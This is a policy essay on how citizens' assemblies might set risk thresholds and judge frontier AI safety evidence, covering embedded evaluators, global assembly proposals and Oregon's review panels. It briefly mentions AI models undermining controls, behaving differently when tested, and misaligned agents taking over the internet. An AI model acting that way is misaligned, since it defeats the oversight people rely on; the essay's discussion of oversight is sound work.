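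Besides risk thresholds, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes capability thresholds, which refer to what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, and red lines, which mark abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

A risk threshold might state that no model may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Citizens could sensibly debate both figures, because they concern what people are willing to lose. But nobody can yet measure that chance reliably enough to say whether a model exceeds the limit. Testing whether a model can break into a well-defended network without help is easier, but that ability means little to people who don't know how much damage could follow.

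The two kinds of threshold can be combined. Citizens could set the risk threshold, specialists could work out which abilities would probably push the risk above it, and regulators could test for those abilities. The specialists' step is the weak point, because they could turn a strict threshold into a lenient test without anyone noticing. The panel should therefore meet again to hear how the specialists got from its threshold to the test.

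Experts seem to support part of this arrangement. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to answer questions about thresholds, and 166 took part, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts or leading research institutions. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies might underestimate risks to stay below them. They also agreed that reliable methods for estimating the risks were lacking, but they did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold.

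The survey shows less support for a public role. In the chart of answers, which seems to run from least to most agreement, people's preferences rank last among four ways to justify a risk threshold. The public also ranks last among six groups that might help set thresholds, and academic and research institutions rank first. "Stakeholder panels" are the most popular answer on who should set thresholds, but these panels usually represent organised interests rather than people chosen by lottery.

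Experts have reason to distrust opinions that people give without hearing evidence, but a citizen panel would form its preferences after briefing and argument, so they might deserve more weight. Some respondents also worked at the kind of institution that ranked first in the survey. The survey is therefore good evidence that experts don't want companies to set thresholds alone, but much weaker evidence that citizens shouldn't set them.

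### Very small chances of very large harm

Citizens who set a risk threshold for AI would have to think about chances much smaller than those they face in daily life. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people has the same expected toll as the certain deaths of 100 people (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000). A panel member could reasonably treat the two differently, because a society may recover from losing 100 people but not from losing a million. Another could reply that each life counts equally, so the two are equally bad. Specialists can explain the calculation, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

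The panel would also have to say whether its limit applies to each release or to many releases together. A panel might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from one release. If companies made ten such releases a year for ten years, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5 per cent (1 − 0.999^100). A panel that judged each release separately could approve all 100 without agreeing to the combined risk.

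Tests can't directly confirm very small chances of failure. If a model shows no serious failure in 54,000 independent tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 18,000 (3 ÷ 54,000), and only if the tests resemble real use. At a billion requests a week, a rate of 1 in 18,000 would mean more than 55,000 serious failures weekly. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

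A very small risk estimate has to depend on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Suppose specialists put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they have made a serious mistake and the risk is really 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the specialists' estimate. Panel members couldn't produce a better estimate themselves, but they could ask how often similar estimates had turned out wrong. They should give little weight to a tiny estimate from anyone who couldn't answer.

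Organisers should also check whether the numbers affect members' answers. They could ask half the panel whether a 1 in 10,000 risk is acceptable and the other half about a 1 in 1,000,000 risk, with everything else the same. If equal shares of both halves said yes, the numbers probably hadn't affected their answers, though with 20 people in each half only a large difference would be visible. In that case, the panel might do better with comparisons, such as whether an AI developer should meet a stricter standard than a nuclear plant operator. Officials could turn the answer into a number, although some experts doubt that limits from other industries apply to AI.

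### Stating values, diagnosing incidents and reviewing institutions

Some supporters of citizens' assemblies would keep them away from technical questions altogether. They would have assemblies state what society values and how much risk it will bear, and review whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would find the causes of technical incidents, because that work is urgent, requires expert knowledge and may involve dangerous details. In an emergency, officials would choose a response and act at once, within limits an assembly had approved beforehand.

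Much of this is convincing. If a model were damaging hospital computers, nobody would want to wait for a panel of 40 people to be briefed. Citizens could still influence the response by setting limits in advance. For instance, an assembly could allow officials to shut down a model for three days without a court order, provided that hospitals kept their access.

The French climate convention, which supporters cite as evidence that assemblies can handle questions of value, is an inexact precedent for an AI assembly that sets a risk threshold. The convention's members started from an emissions target and worked out policies to reach it fairly, while the AI assembly would choose the target itself.

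Diagnosis and review are also harder to separate than the argument suggests. If an assembly had to decide whether OpenAI acted responsibly after SecureBio reported the missing refusals, its answer would depend partly on diagnosing whether the update had fixed the underlying weakness or had only trained the variant to refuse those particular requests. The assembly could take that diagnosis from specialists, but then whoever chose the specialists would have a large influence on the verdict.

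Urgency is also no longer an objection once the emergency is over. Like a civil jury, an assembly with several months and opposing witnesses might reach a sound view on why a company missed a fault. It would judge explanations that specialists had already produced, which is much easier than finding the fault.

A claim that a model is safe to release doesn't fit neatly under any of the four tasks. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so there is no incident to diagnose, and panel members can't apply their values until someone tells them what the model is likely to do. A better approach would let citizens examine technical claims without asking them to certify the claims as true. They could decide whether the company had answered the main objections and what should happen while doubts remained.

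### Secrecy, dangerous details and speed

A panel could do even this only if it saw enough of the evidence. Companies have commercial reasons to keep test records private, and governments may classify some of them. One remedy is to choose perhaps six of the 40 members by a second lottery, have them sign confidentiality agreements, and let them compare the private records with the public summary. These members would then tell the rest of the panel whether the summary was fair.

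Six beginners could easily miss a problem in thousands of pages, so an independent specialist should read the records with them. Classified material would be harder to handle because security checks might exclude people with foreign relatives, debts or criminal records, and the group that saw the most evidence would then be the least representative. Organisers could reduce this problem by using checks only where the law required them. The cleared members still couldn't explain all their reasons in public, so outsiders would have to take part of the verdict on trust.

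Dangerous information is often easier to handle, because members seldom need it. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a panel would need to know how often it had helped in tests, how it compared with other sources, and whether its safeguards had worked, but not the instructions themselves. SecureBio reported that an early variant rarely refused a set of requests and that a later one always refused them, and a lay reader can understand that fault without seeing the requests. If critics disputed whether a detail was too dangerous to share, an independent specialist could decide. The developer shouldn't decide, because it might classify results as dangerous when they are only embarrassing.

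Speed is probably the most serious of the three limits. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. In between, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for updated versions of two other models, on 7 October and the addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several more recent cards, including one for a cybersecurity model.

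A citizens' jury that started on the day GPT-6 Astra came out and took the average five weeks would have reported in early October, about six weeks before the next Astra model. But to start that day, organisers would have had to choose the members and write the briefing before anyone outside OpenAI had seen the model's results.

A standing panel would avoid much of this delay. Organisers could draw 60 people by lottery, train them once, and call them together for each important release over the next year, replacing a third of them every four months. Members would get better at reading system cards and would remember what a company had promised last time. They might also become friendly with the company's staff or start to think like insiders. Far fewer people could spare occasional weekends for a year than could spare four days, so members would need generous pay and a legal right to time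 off work.

A standing panel might save time by looking only at what changed since the last model, but it could then miss a slow decline. If each of ten successive models misbehaved 10 per cent more often than the one before, each comparison might show little change, but the tenth would misbehave 2.6 times as often as the model the panel originally approved. The panel should therefore compare each new model with the last one it examined in full, as well as with the previous model.

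Even a standing panel would struggle to finish before a release at the current pace. SecureBio received the updated launch candidates on 6 November and had a week to deliver its final report. That left four days before the release, hardly enough time for lay members to hear opposing witnesses on the report. The company would have to wait for the panel, or the panel would have to set its conditions in advance and check afterwards whether the company had met them.

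## Proposals to give a citizens' assembly authority over frontier AI

The citizen panels on AI that have met so far could only advise. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly with far more influence, independent of AI companies and national governments, to slow the development of frontier AI. Hélène Landemore is the political theorist who wrote *Democratic Reason*, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

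When the essay appeared on 23 September, the heads of several leading companies had just agreed that the race was too fast, and more than 1,300 employees of such companies had asked Washington to back an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang argue that this agreement changes little because there are two races, one among American companies and one between the United States and China. Companies and officials argue against binding regulation mainly by saying that China would win if America slowed down, so the race between countries gives the companies an excuse to race each other.

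### A stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma

Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt is named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but the stag would then escape. Everyone would rather have a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects somebody else to leave.

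Some invented numbers show how this works. The table gives what one company gains, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 6 | 6 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 6, so it should slow down only if p is above 60 per cent. This condition is harder to meet with more rivals. If each of five rivals is 90 per cent likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, so the company should race even though it trusts each of them. If each were 95 per cent likely to keep its word, the chance would be 77 per cent and the company should slow down.

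Small gains in trust can therefore change the outcome, so Landemore and Tang seek assurance rather than a world authority that could force everyone to slow down. They think assurance requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness that all sides believe.

The argument depends on what a company gains by racing while its rival slows down. If that is worth 12 instead of 6, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and assurance backfires, because a company that is sure its rivals will slow down has a reason to race. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. If racing ahead carries a chance r of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, the lead is worth 12 × (1 − r), which is less than the 10 from slowing down together only if r is above about 17 per cent. The game would therefore look like a prisoner's dilemma to a government that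 put the risk at 5 per cent, but like a stag hunt to one that put it at 25 per cent.

The American president seems to value a lead in AI highly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown and quotes the president as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". This was a politician's remark to reporters, and it may not reflect what officials would accept in a negotiation. But a government that held this view would need to be convinced that the risk was large before it cared whether China was keeping a promise.

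### Evaluators inside the companies

Landemore and Tang think verification is already taking shape. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment during training and in finished models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, adds that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's risk teams and could publish without its editorial control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same pledge within hours.

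Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work among a bank's staff. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank doesn't choose its supervisors. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that within a week, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for the companies to meet.

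Anthropic acted first, and had started giving this access to a team from METR by 15 October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators would see the private material and publish their conclusions. It also said evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

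OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
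- Transluce is spending six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is studying the models' internal computations, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. The article also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which someone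 with a complaint about the company is unlikely to want. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Some of the terms would be useful to a citizen panel. Under one that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Lay members couldn't check the missing finding, but they could ask an OpenAI executive why the company had refused to confirm it.

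### Whether an assembly would be a better witness

Landemore and Tang don't think these evaluators can reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The companies engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds that the evaluators apply. A competitor could suspect that the evaluators saw only what the company wanted them to see.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company is keeping to an agreed pace, and an evaluator would clear an honest company 95 per cent of the time. If the company controlled the evaluator's access, the evaluator might also clear a cheating company 70 per cent of the time. A clean report would then raise the rival's confidence only to 58 per cent (0.95 ÷ 1.65), just short of the 60 per cent it needed in the stag hunt. If the evaluator could look anywhere, it might clear a cheating company only 10 per cent of the time, and a clean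 report would raise the rival's confidence to 90 per cent.

A citizens' assembly that only listened to the first evaluator wouldn't improve on 58 per cent, for the reason Dietrich and List gave about juries with shared evidence. Even if its members judged honestly, they would be relying on an inspection that could miss a great deal. To do better, the assembly would have to influence the inspection, for example by choosing the evaluators or insisting that they be allowed to read internal messages. It could also set the risk threshold in place of the companies, which is the task citizens are best qualified to do.

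An assembly might add less to trust between American companies than Landemore and Tang suppose. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, so each company has some reason to believe what METR reports about the other. Wider access and a common threshold would probably increase that trust more than another body would.

The case for a new witness is much stronger between governments, because Beijing has little reason to believe an American non-profit that American companies invited in. Amodei also presents his plan as a way to gain time without giving up the United States' lead, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines cooperation with China on safety with "holding the line on export controls". A Chinese official could fairly read this as asking China to stay in second place. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf,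 2026) expresses a similar suspicion about the companies, noting that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. An assembly with no stake in who leads could at least propose a pace without raising that suspicion.

A global assembly would have to persuade governments to accept its members. If organisers shared out 100 seats by population, about 18 would go to India, 17 to China and four to the United States. The US government might well refuse to let such a body judge American companies, but giving Americans more seats would make the assembly less representative of humanity. Some members would go home to governments that punish dissent, so the assembly would need secret ballots and perhaps anonymity. However credible the assembly was, evaluators could enter a Chinese or American laboratory only if that country's government or the company let them in.

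### A consultation through chatbots

A month before the essay with Tang, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a plan that could start sooner. She would prefer several years of in-person meetings, ending in a global assembly, but fears there isn't time. She had already called for a permanent global assembly in 2024, hoping the UN's Summit of the Future would launch one.

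Under the plan, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, which each have around a billion users, would first ask people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI within months, and show separately where regions disagreed. People from around the world would then discuss the draft online in groups led by AI facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would consider the draft, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could approve, change or replace it.

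There is some evidence that the early steps in Landemore's proposal are feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. The Collective Constitutional AI project produced a model that was less biased in some areas than the standard one. Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. These examples show that companies can ask questions on a large scale, but none gave the public control over a decision.

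Landemore raises several objections herself. One is that chatbot users don't represent humanity. She answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That is a reason to treat the draft as temporary, but it doesn't help people without internet access if companies start following the draft straight away. She also cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 AI models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent. Such models could change the public's answers when summarising them, without anyone noticing. She would have several models debate the summary and leave a record of their disagreements, although she concedes that a few companies would still control all the models.

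The chatbots could also influence the answers before anyone summarised them, since AI systems are already more persuasive than champion debaters. A chatbot that asked about the benefits of AI before its dangers might shift millions of answers slightly in the same direction. Landemore's later stages, in which people argue with each other, would correct some of this. In an essay for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise AI simulations that replace citizens altogether.

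A consultation that asks people what they want from AI might also miss alignment. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI safety wouldn't come up by default in most assemblies outside a few countries. It compares this to a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s, which might have treated air pollution as urgent and climate change as a distant problem, a verdict governments could then have cited for decades. The worry seems reasonable, since the Swiss assembly heard no talk on alignment and made no proposal about it.

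### Smaller designs and official steps

Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data and AI, set out five templates for global deliberation in 2024. One would have citizens review scientific reports. This is probably the closest of all the designs to a panel that judges safety evidence. It would avoid part of the problem of speed, because a report on the whole field doesn't become obsolete with each new model. But a review of such a broad report wouldn't establish whether a regulator should allow a particular release.

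The same organisation is the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign launched a white paper around meetings in Geneva in July 2026, and at the end of the month it published recommendations for how the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance could support a citizens' track. In September it was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The campaign has many partners but is still asking for a formal place in the UN's process.

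*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* divides the work among several juries that would sit at the same time, one of them reviewing safety. Another jury would settle conflicts between them, and a public record would cover every hearing. This would let the safety jury spend all its time on the evidence. But the hardest question is what to do when one jury finds that a system isn't safe enough and another finds that the economy needs it, and the jury deciding that question wouldn't have heard most of the testimony.

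A proposed American council would give its 100 members three months of training, far more than the four days in Lausanne. That might be enough to teach them how alignment tests fail. But like a standing panel, the council would have to pay its members generously, and it would still lose many of the people chosen by lottery. Whoever designed the training would also have more influence than any single witness.

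Official action has been modest. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has called for a citizens' assembly on AI. Ireland is a promising place for one because its parliament has taken earlier assemblies seriously, most famously the one that preceded the 2018 referendum on abortion. But a committee can only recommend an assembly, and both houses have to vote to set one up. Even then, an assembly could change Irish law without binding a developer in California.

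The larger designs differ mostly in how closely they connect citizens to the evidence and to a decision:

| Design | What goes in | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | Verification of what companies are doing | Citizens from around the world | Rivals gain confidence that others are slowing down |
| Landemore's consultation | Chatbot users' wishes, then discussion in person and online | A final global assembly | Principles with no legal force |
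| Citizens' Track on AI | Views from community and global assemblies | Governments | Whatever governments agree to do |
| *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* | A separate subject for each jury | The juries, with another to settle conflicts | Verdicts and a public record |

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* would give citizens a narrower job, which includes reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately.

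### What would make anyone obey

Landemore doesn't expect a global AI constitution to bind anyone in court. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments and campaigners cite the declaration, and states that break it suffer some damage to their reputation. She adds that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power.

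The threat about chips would work best on countries that need to import them and least on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones. The comparison with the declaration also implies a long wait, since the declaration's influence grew over decades. But Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the internet. Landemore would reply that the chatbot consultation could produce a draft in months, but a draft that new would not have had time to acquire the authority she hopes for.

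A government can also guess the verdict in advance. Hendrix found that in five polls, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An administration that opposes a slowdown would therefore see little to gain from convening an assembly, while a company that wanted its rivals to slow down might be glad to pay for one. Even if the public accepted the assembly's verdict, that wouldn't by itself oblige a government to act.

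The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the focus on lotteries and deliberation, and argues that researchers should pay more attention to enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. This is a serious objection to a temporary assembly, whose members go home after they report. Denmark's early gene technology panel had unions and environmental groups to continue its argument, and a global assembly on AI would need something similar. A permanent assembly could follow up its own recommendations, but it would need continued funding.

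### Who pays, and what stops a rubber stamp

A global assembly would cost more than the French climate convention's €6.7 million because of travel and interpreters, but a large AI company could easily afford it. Company funding would raise the same problem that Landemore and Tang see in evaluators hired by the companies. Landemore asks company heads to fund and run the early consultation because they can reach the most people, but wants governments to publicly fund the assemblies that follow. In her plan, the UN would convene the final assembly and ensure that companies didn't end up controlling the process they had started.

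The UN could protect the final assembly but could not correct a biased consultation that came before it. An earlier safeguard would be to require every frontier developer to pay a fee to an independent body before the assembly met, so that no company could withdraw its money after an unwelcome verdict. Governments would have to legislate for the fee, which would take longer than asking Altman or Amodei for a donation.

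Money is only one way to control an assembly. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam, in the collection by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, warn that online participation can attract many people without giving them real influence unless institutions commit to it. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input, which funded ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. She writes that the programme never came close to what the company's reach could support, and she recommends official standing and a commitment to act on the results.

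Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. None gives citizens a role, although his September essay welcomed more time for public deliberation. If Congress passed those principles and then convened an assembly on how to carry them out, its members could only approve or adjust a decision already made. To have real authority, they would have to meet before the speed limits were set, and the law would have to commit to a specific response if they found the evidence inadequate, such as a 60-day delay to the next release.

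Landemore and Tang want an assembly that can reassure rivals. Organisers who believe that reassurance will prevent a catastrophe may therefore hope for a reassuring verdict. But if the assembly cleared every company, rivals would learn nothing from its approval. The assembly would have to be free to announce that it couldn't tell whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace, even if the announcement restarted the race.

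## Whether a panel's verdict persuades everyone else

Almost everyone outside a citizens' assembly on AI would learn only what it had decided, however well it did its work. Few would read a 319-page system card to check its verdict, so most would have to decide whether to rely on the members, as people rely on a friend who has read a contract they haven't.

### Relying on people who had time to look

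In 2012 the political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren proposed that mini-publics could serve the wider public as trusted proxies. Warren and Gastil develop the idea in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (2015). Nobody has time to study every public question, they note, so people have to trust others on most of them. It is reasonable to trust someone who shares your interests in a question and is competent to deal with it.

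People can often judge this about a doctor, because licensing bodies certify doctors and punish the bad ones. It is harder to judge in politics, because the people who know most about an issue usually have a side and use their knowledge to defend it. Voters without a side seldom know much. Warren and Gastil think a panel can be both informed and impartial, since a lottery mostly picks people with no strong stake and the briefing then teaches them about the subject.

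A panel's verdict can persuade the public only if people have heard of the panel, see its members as people like themselves, and believe that no sponsor or interest group controlled it. The Swiss survey found that few people trust technology companies with AI, so the public probably wouldn't see a panel as independent if a developer hosted it to judge its own model.

A citizens' assembly in British Columbia provides some evidence that voters do think this way. In 2004 the Canadian province asked 170 citizens to review its electoral system. After ten months, more than 90 per cent of them backed the single transferable vote, a complicated alternative in which voters rank the candidates. In the referendum of May 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters supported it, just short of the 60 per cent required.

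Most voters knew little about the proposed system. According to surveys that Warren and Gastil review, about three-fifths of voters distrusted politics and mainly wanted to know whether the assembly consisted of "people like us". A more educated group also asked whether the members were competent. In both groups, people who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote yes. The Loop's *How minipublics can help democracy* describes a similar pattern in later research, where people who saw a panel's members as like themselves were more supportive of the panel and its conclusions.

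The voters who knew most about the assembly may have been those who already wanted reform. Warren and Gastil also cite a second referendum in 2009 as evidence that the assembly influenced voters, because people had largely forgotten it by then and the yes vote fell to 39 per cent. But four years had passed and there had been another campaign, so the fall could have had other causes.

Panel members' likeness to the public is a better reason to trust their view of acceptable risk than their reading of a test result. It may reassure outsiders that the members weren't hiding a financial interest, but it doesn't make the members better at interpreting the tests.

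### A page for every voter in Oregon

The American state of Oregon has gone furthest in putting a panel's conclusions in front of the public. Oregonians vote directly on many proposed laws, and in 2009 the legislature created the Citizens' Initiative Review to help them. For each review, organisers choose about 24 registered voters by a lottery that roughly matches the state's population. Over five days, the panel questions campaigners for and against the measure, hears neutral witnesses it has asked for, and writes a one-page statement. (The 2014 panels were smaller and shorter, and had no neutral witnesses.)

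The statement begins with key findings, which a large majority of the panel usually supports. The best arguments on each side follow, and in the early reviews the statement also gave the panel's vote. Members who favour the measure draft the case for it, opponents draft the case against it, and each side revises its text after hearing the other's criticism. The state then prints the one-page statement in the official pamphlet it posts to every household with a registered voter.

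That distribution matters, since 58 per cent of respondents in a 2014 telephone survey said they had learned of the review from the pamphlet and 25 per cent from the mass media. Even so, only 54 per cent of voters had heard of it, up from 40 per cent in 2010. Two-thirds of those who had heard of it read the statements, or roughly 36 per cent of all voters.

Oregonians who knew of the review seem to have respected it. In an online survey from the same year, 48 per cent of voters rated the panels' judgement good or very good, the same share as for criminal juries. The figure was 36 per cent for the state legislature and 19 per cent for Congress.

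### What readers learned

*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments on 13 such reviews held in five American states between 2010 and 2018. In the month before each election, the researchers recruited voters who hadn't yet seen the official guide or the panel's statement. They randomly chose what each person would read, then asked whether certain claims about the measure were true or false and how confident the person was. In all, 10,872 voters answered questions about 82 claims.

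| What the comparison group read | Correct answers | What the other group read | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No panel statement | 44% | The panel's statement | About 54% |
| Official guide only | 44% | The panel's statement only | 50% |
| Official guide only | 49% | Official guide and panel's statement | 60% |

The rows cover different sets of reviews, so they aren't directly comparable. Gastil and colleagues also give about 60 per cent for readers in the first row, but 54 per cent fits the gain of about 10 percentage points they report alongside it.

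The average gain was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, which puts a typical reader ahead of about 57 per cent of the people who hadn't read the statement. Readers did significantly better on 33 of the 69 claims with enough answers to test, and significantly worse on three. After a correction for the large number of tests, 21 of the improvements and none of the declines remained significant.

Democrats and Republicans gained about equally in accuracy. If readers had rejected facts that were awkward for their party, the party that started out less accurate on a claim should have gained less from the statement. In the two largest experiments, both on labels for genetically modified food, Democrats started out more accurate on three of 18 claims. Republicans gained more than Democrats on one of those three, though that difference may have been chance, since it disappeared after the same kind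 of correction. There was no clear difference on the other two.

Other evidence suggests that people accept corrections from a panel. Using some of the same surveys, Már and Gastil found in 2020 that people with less accurate beliefs became more accurate by a larger margin after reading a statement. But the surveys compared readers with non-readers rather than the same people before and after reading, so they can't show how many people gave up a mistaken belief.

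Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, went back to the 13 experiments to see who had benefited. Education, sex, age and interest in politics made no difference to how much readers gained. White readers gained slightly more than Asian, Black and Hispanic readers. For example, reading the statement raised the share who were both correct and confident by about 10 points among white people and seven points among Hispanic people. Ársælsson and Gastil suggest that minority readers may doubt whether a panel of 20 to 24 people in a mostly white state includes anyone who shares their experience, but they couldn't test this directly.

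AI is less closely tied to party than many American issues, and a panel's statement might reach people before that changes. Ársælsson and Gastil expect questions about AI to become politicised once they reach the policy agenda. So the equal gains among Democrats and Republicans on food labels are encouraging, but they don't guarantee the same result for an AI system that one party's president has praised.

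The questions also tested people on claims from the panels' own statements, so the experiments show that a panel can pass on its beliefs to many strangers in one page. That is good if the panel is right. But if an AI panel wrongly wrote that a model "behaves the same whether or not it is being tested", readers would probably pick up the mistake just as easily.

### A change of vote without a gain in knowledge

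The first Oregon review, in 2010, was the only one of the 13 that didn't improve readers' knowledge. It concerned a proposal for longer mandatory prison sentences, which had nearly 70 per cent support beforehand. Most panel members arrived undecided, and they ended up 21 to 3 against it. Conservatives on the panel opposed it even though the Republican Party favoured it.

The statement strongly affected people who read it. In an online experiment that Warren and Gastil describe, two-thirds of voters who saw no statement supported the measure, compared with 40 per cent of those who read the panel's page. The effect on the election would have been much smaller, because only 40 per cent of Oregonians had heard of the review that year. If two-thirds of those people read the statement, as in 2014, and all reacted as people did in the experiment, statewide support would have fallen by about seven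 points (0.40 × 0.67 × 27), leaving a clear majority in favour.

Readers may have learned something the true-or-false questions didn't cover, or been persuaded by an argument about fairness, which such questions can't test. But some may simply have seen a vote of 21 to 3 and followed it. In the same experiment, though, reading the page made people less certain how to vote and more inclined to think they needed further information. This is somewhat reassuring, because someone copying the panel would have no obvious reason to feel less certain.

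Trust in the panel explains little of its influence. Gastil and colleagues found that readers with more faith in ordinary people's discussions learned only modestly more. The Living Library's *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* summarises another set of experiments on these reviews, in which voters tended to be unsure about the panels or to distrust them. Telling voters more about how the panels worked didn't raise their trust, but the panels' statements persuaded them largely regardless of how much they trusted the panels.

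This doesn't fit well with the theory of trusted proxies, in which people defer to a panel because they trust it. Perhaps a clear page with arguments from both sides is persuasive whoever wrote it. The experiments can't settle this, because no participants read the same page credited to a different author. Organisers of an AI panel could easily test the idea by telling some readers that citizens wrote the summary and others that a government office did.

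### Accepting a decision one dislikes

A panel's verdict on AI would also need to be acceptable to people who still disagreed with it after reading the reasons. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested this with 1,309 people in Ireland, where about two-thirds of voters had heard of the national citizens' assembly. They asked people whether they supported a plan to pay every adult €200 a week in place of most welfare benefits. Each person then read an invented account of how Ireland had decided the question, always against that person's wishes.

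Some accounts included no panel. In others, a panel had recommended the course that parliament or the voters then took, so it too had disagreed with the reader. In the rest, the panel had agreed with the reader, but parliament or a referendum had overruled it. Readers rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

| Feature of the process | Change in fairness | Change in acceptance |
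|---|---|---|
| A panel, and the final decision followed it | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| A panel, but the final decision went against it | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| A referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

The panel rows show the difference from a process with no panel. An increase of 0.58 on a ten-point scale is real but modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and letting everyone vote had twice the effect. People on the losing side were apparently more willing to accept the result when a group of ordinary citizens had studied the question and also decided against them.

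Most of the effect came from people with little trust in politicians. How important people thought the issue was and how strongly they felt about it made no clear difference. A panel on AI safety might therefore do most to reassure people who distrust the officials and companies involved, who are also the people those officials and companies find hardest to convince.

An Irish sample is a favourable test, since few other countries have held such well-known assemblies. The sample also underrepresented people with little education or interest in politics. The subject was policy, and people may accept being outvoted on welfare payments more readily than a panel's finding that a system they fear is safe.

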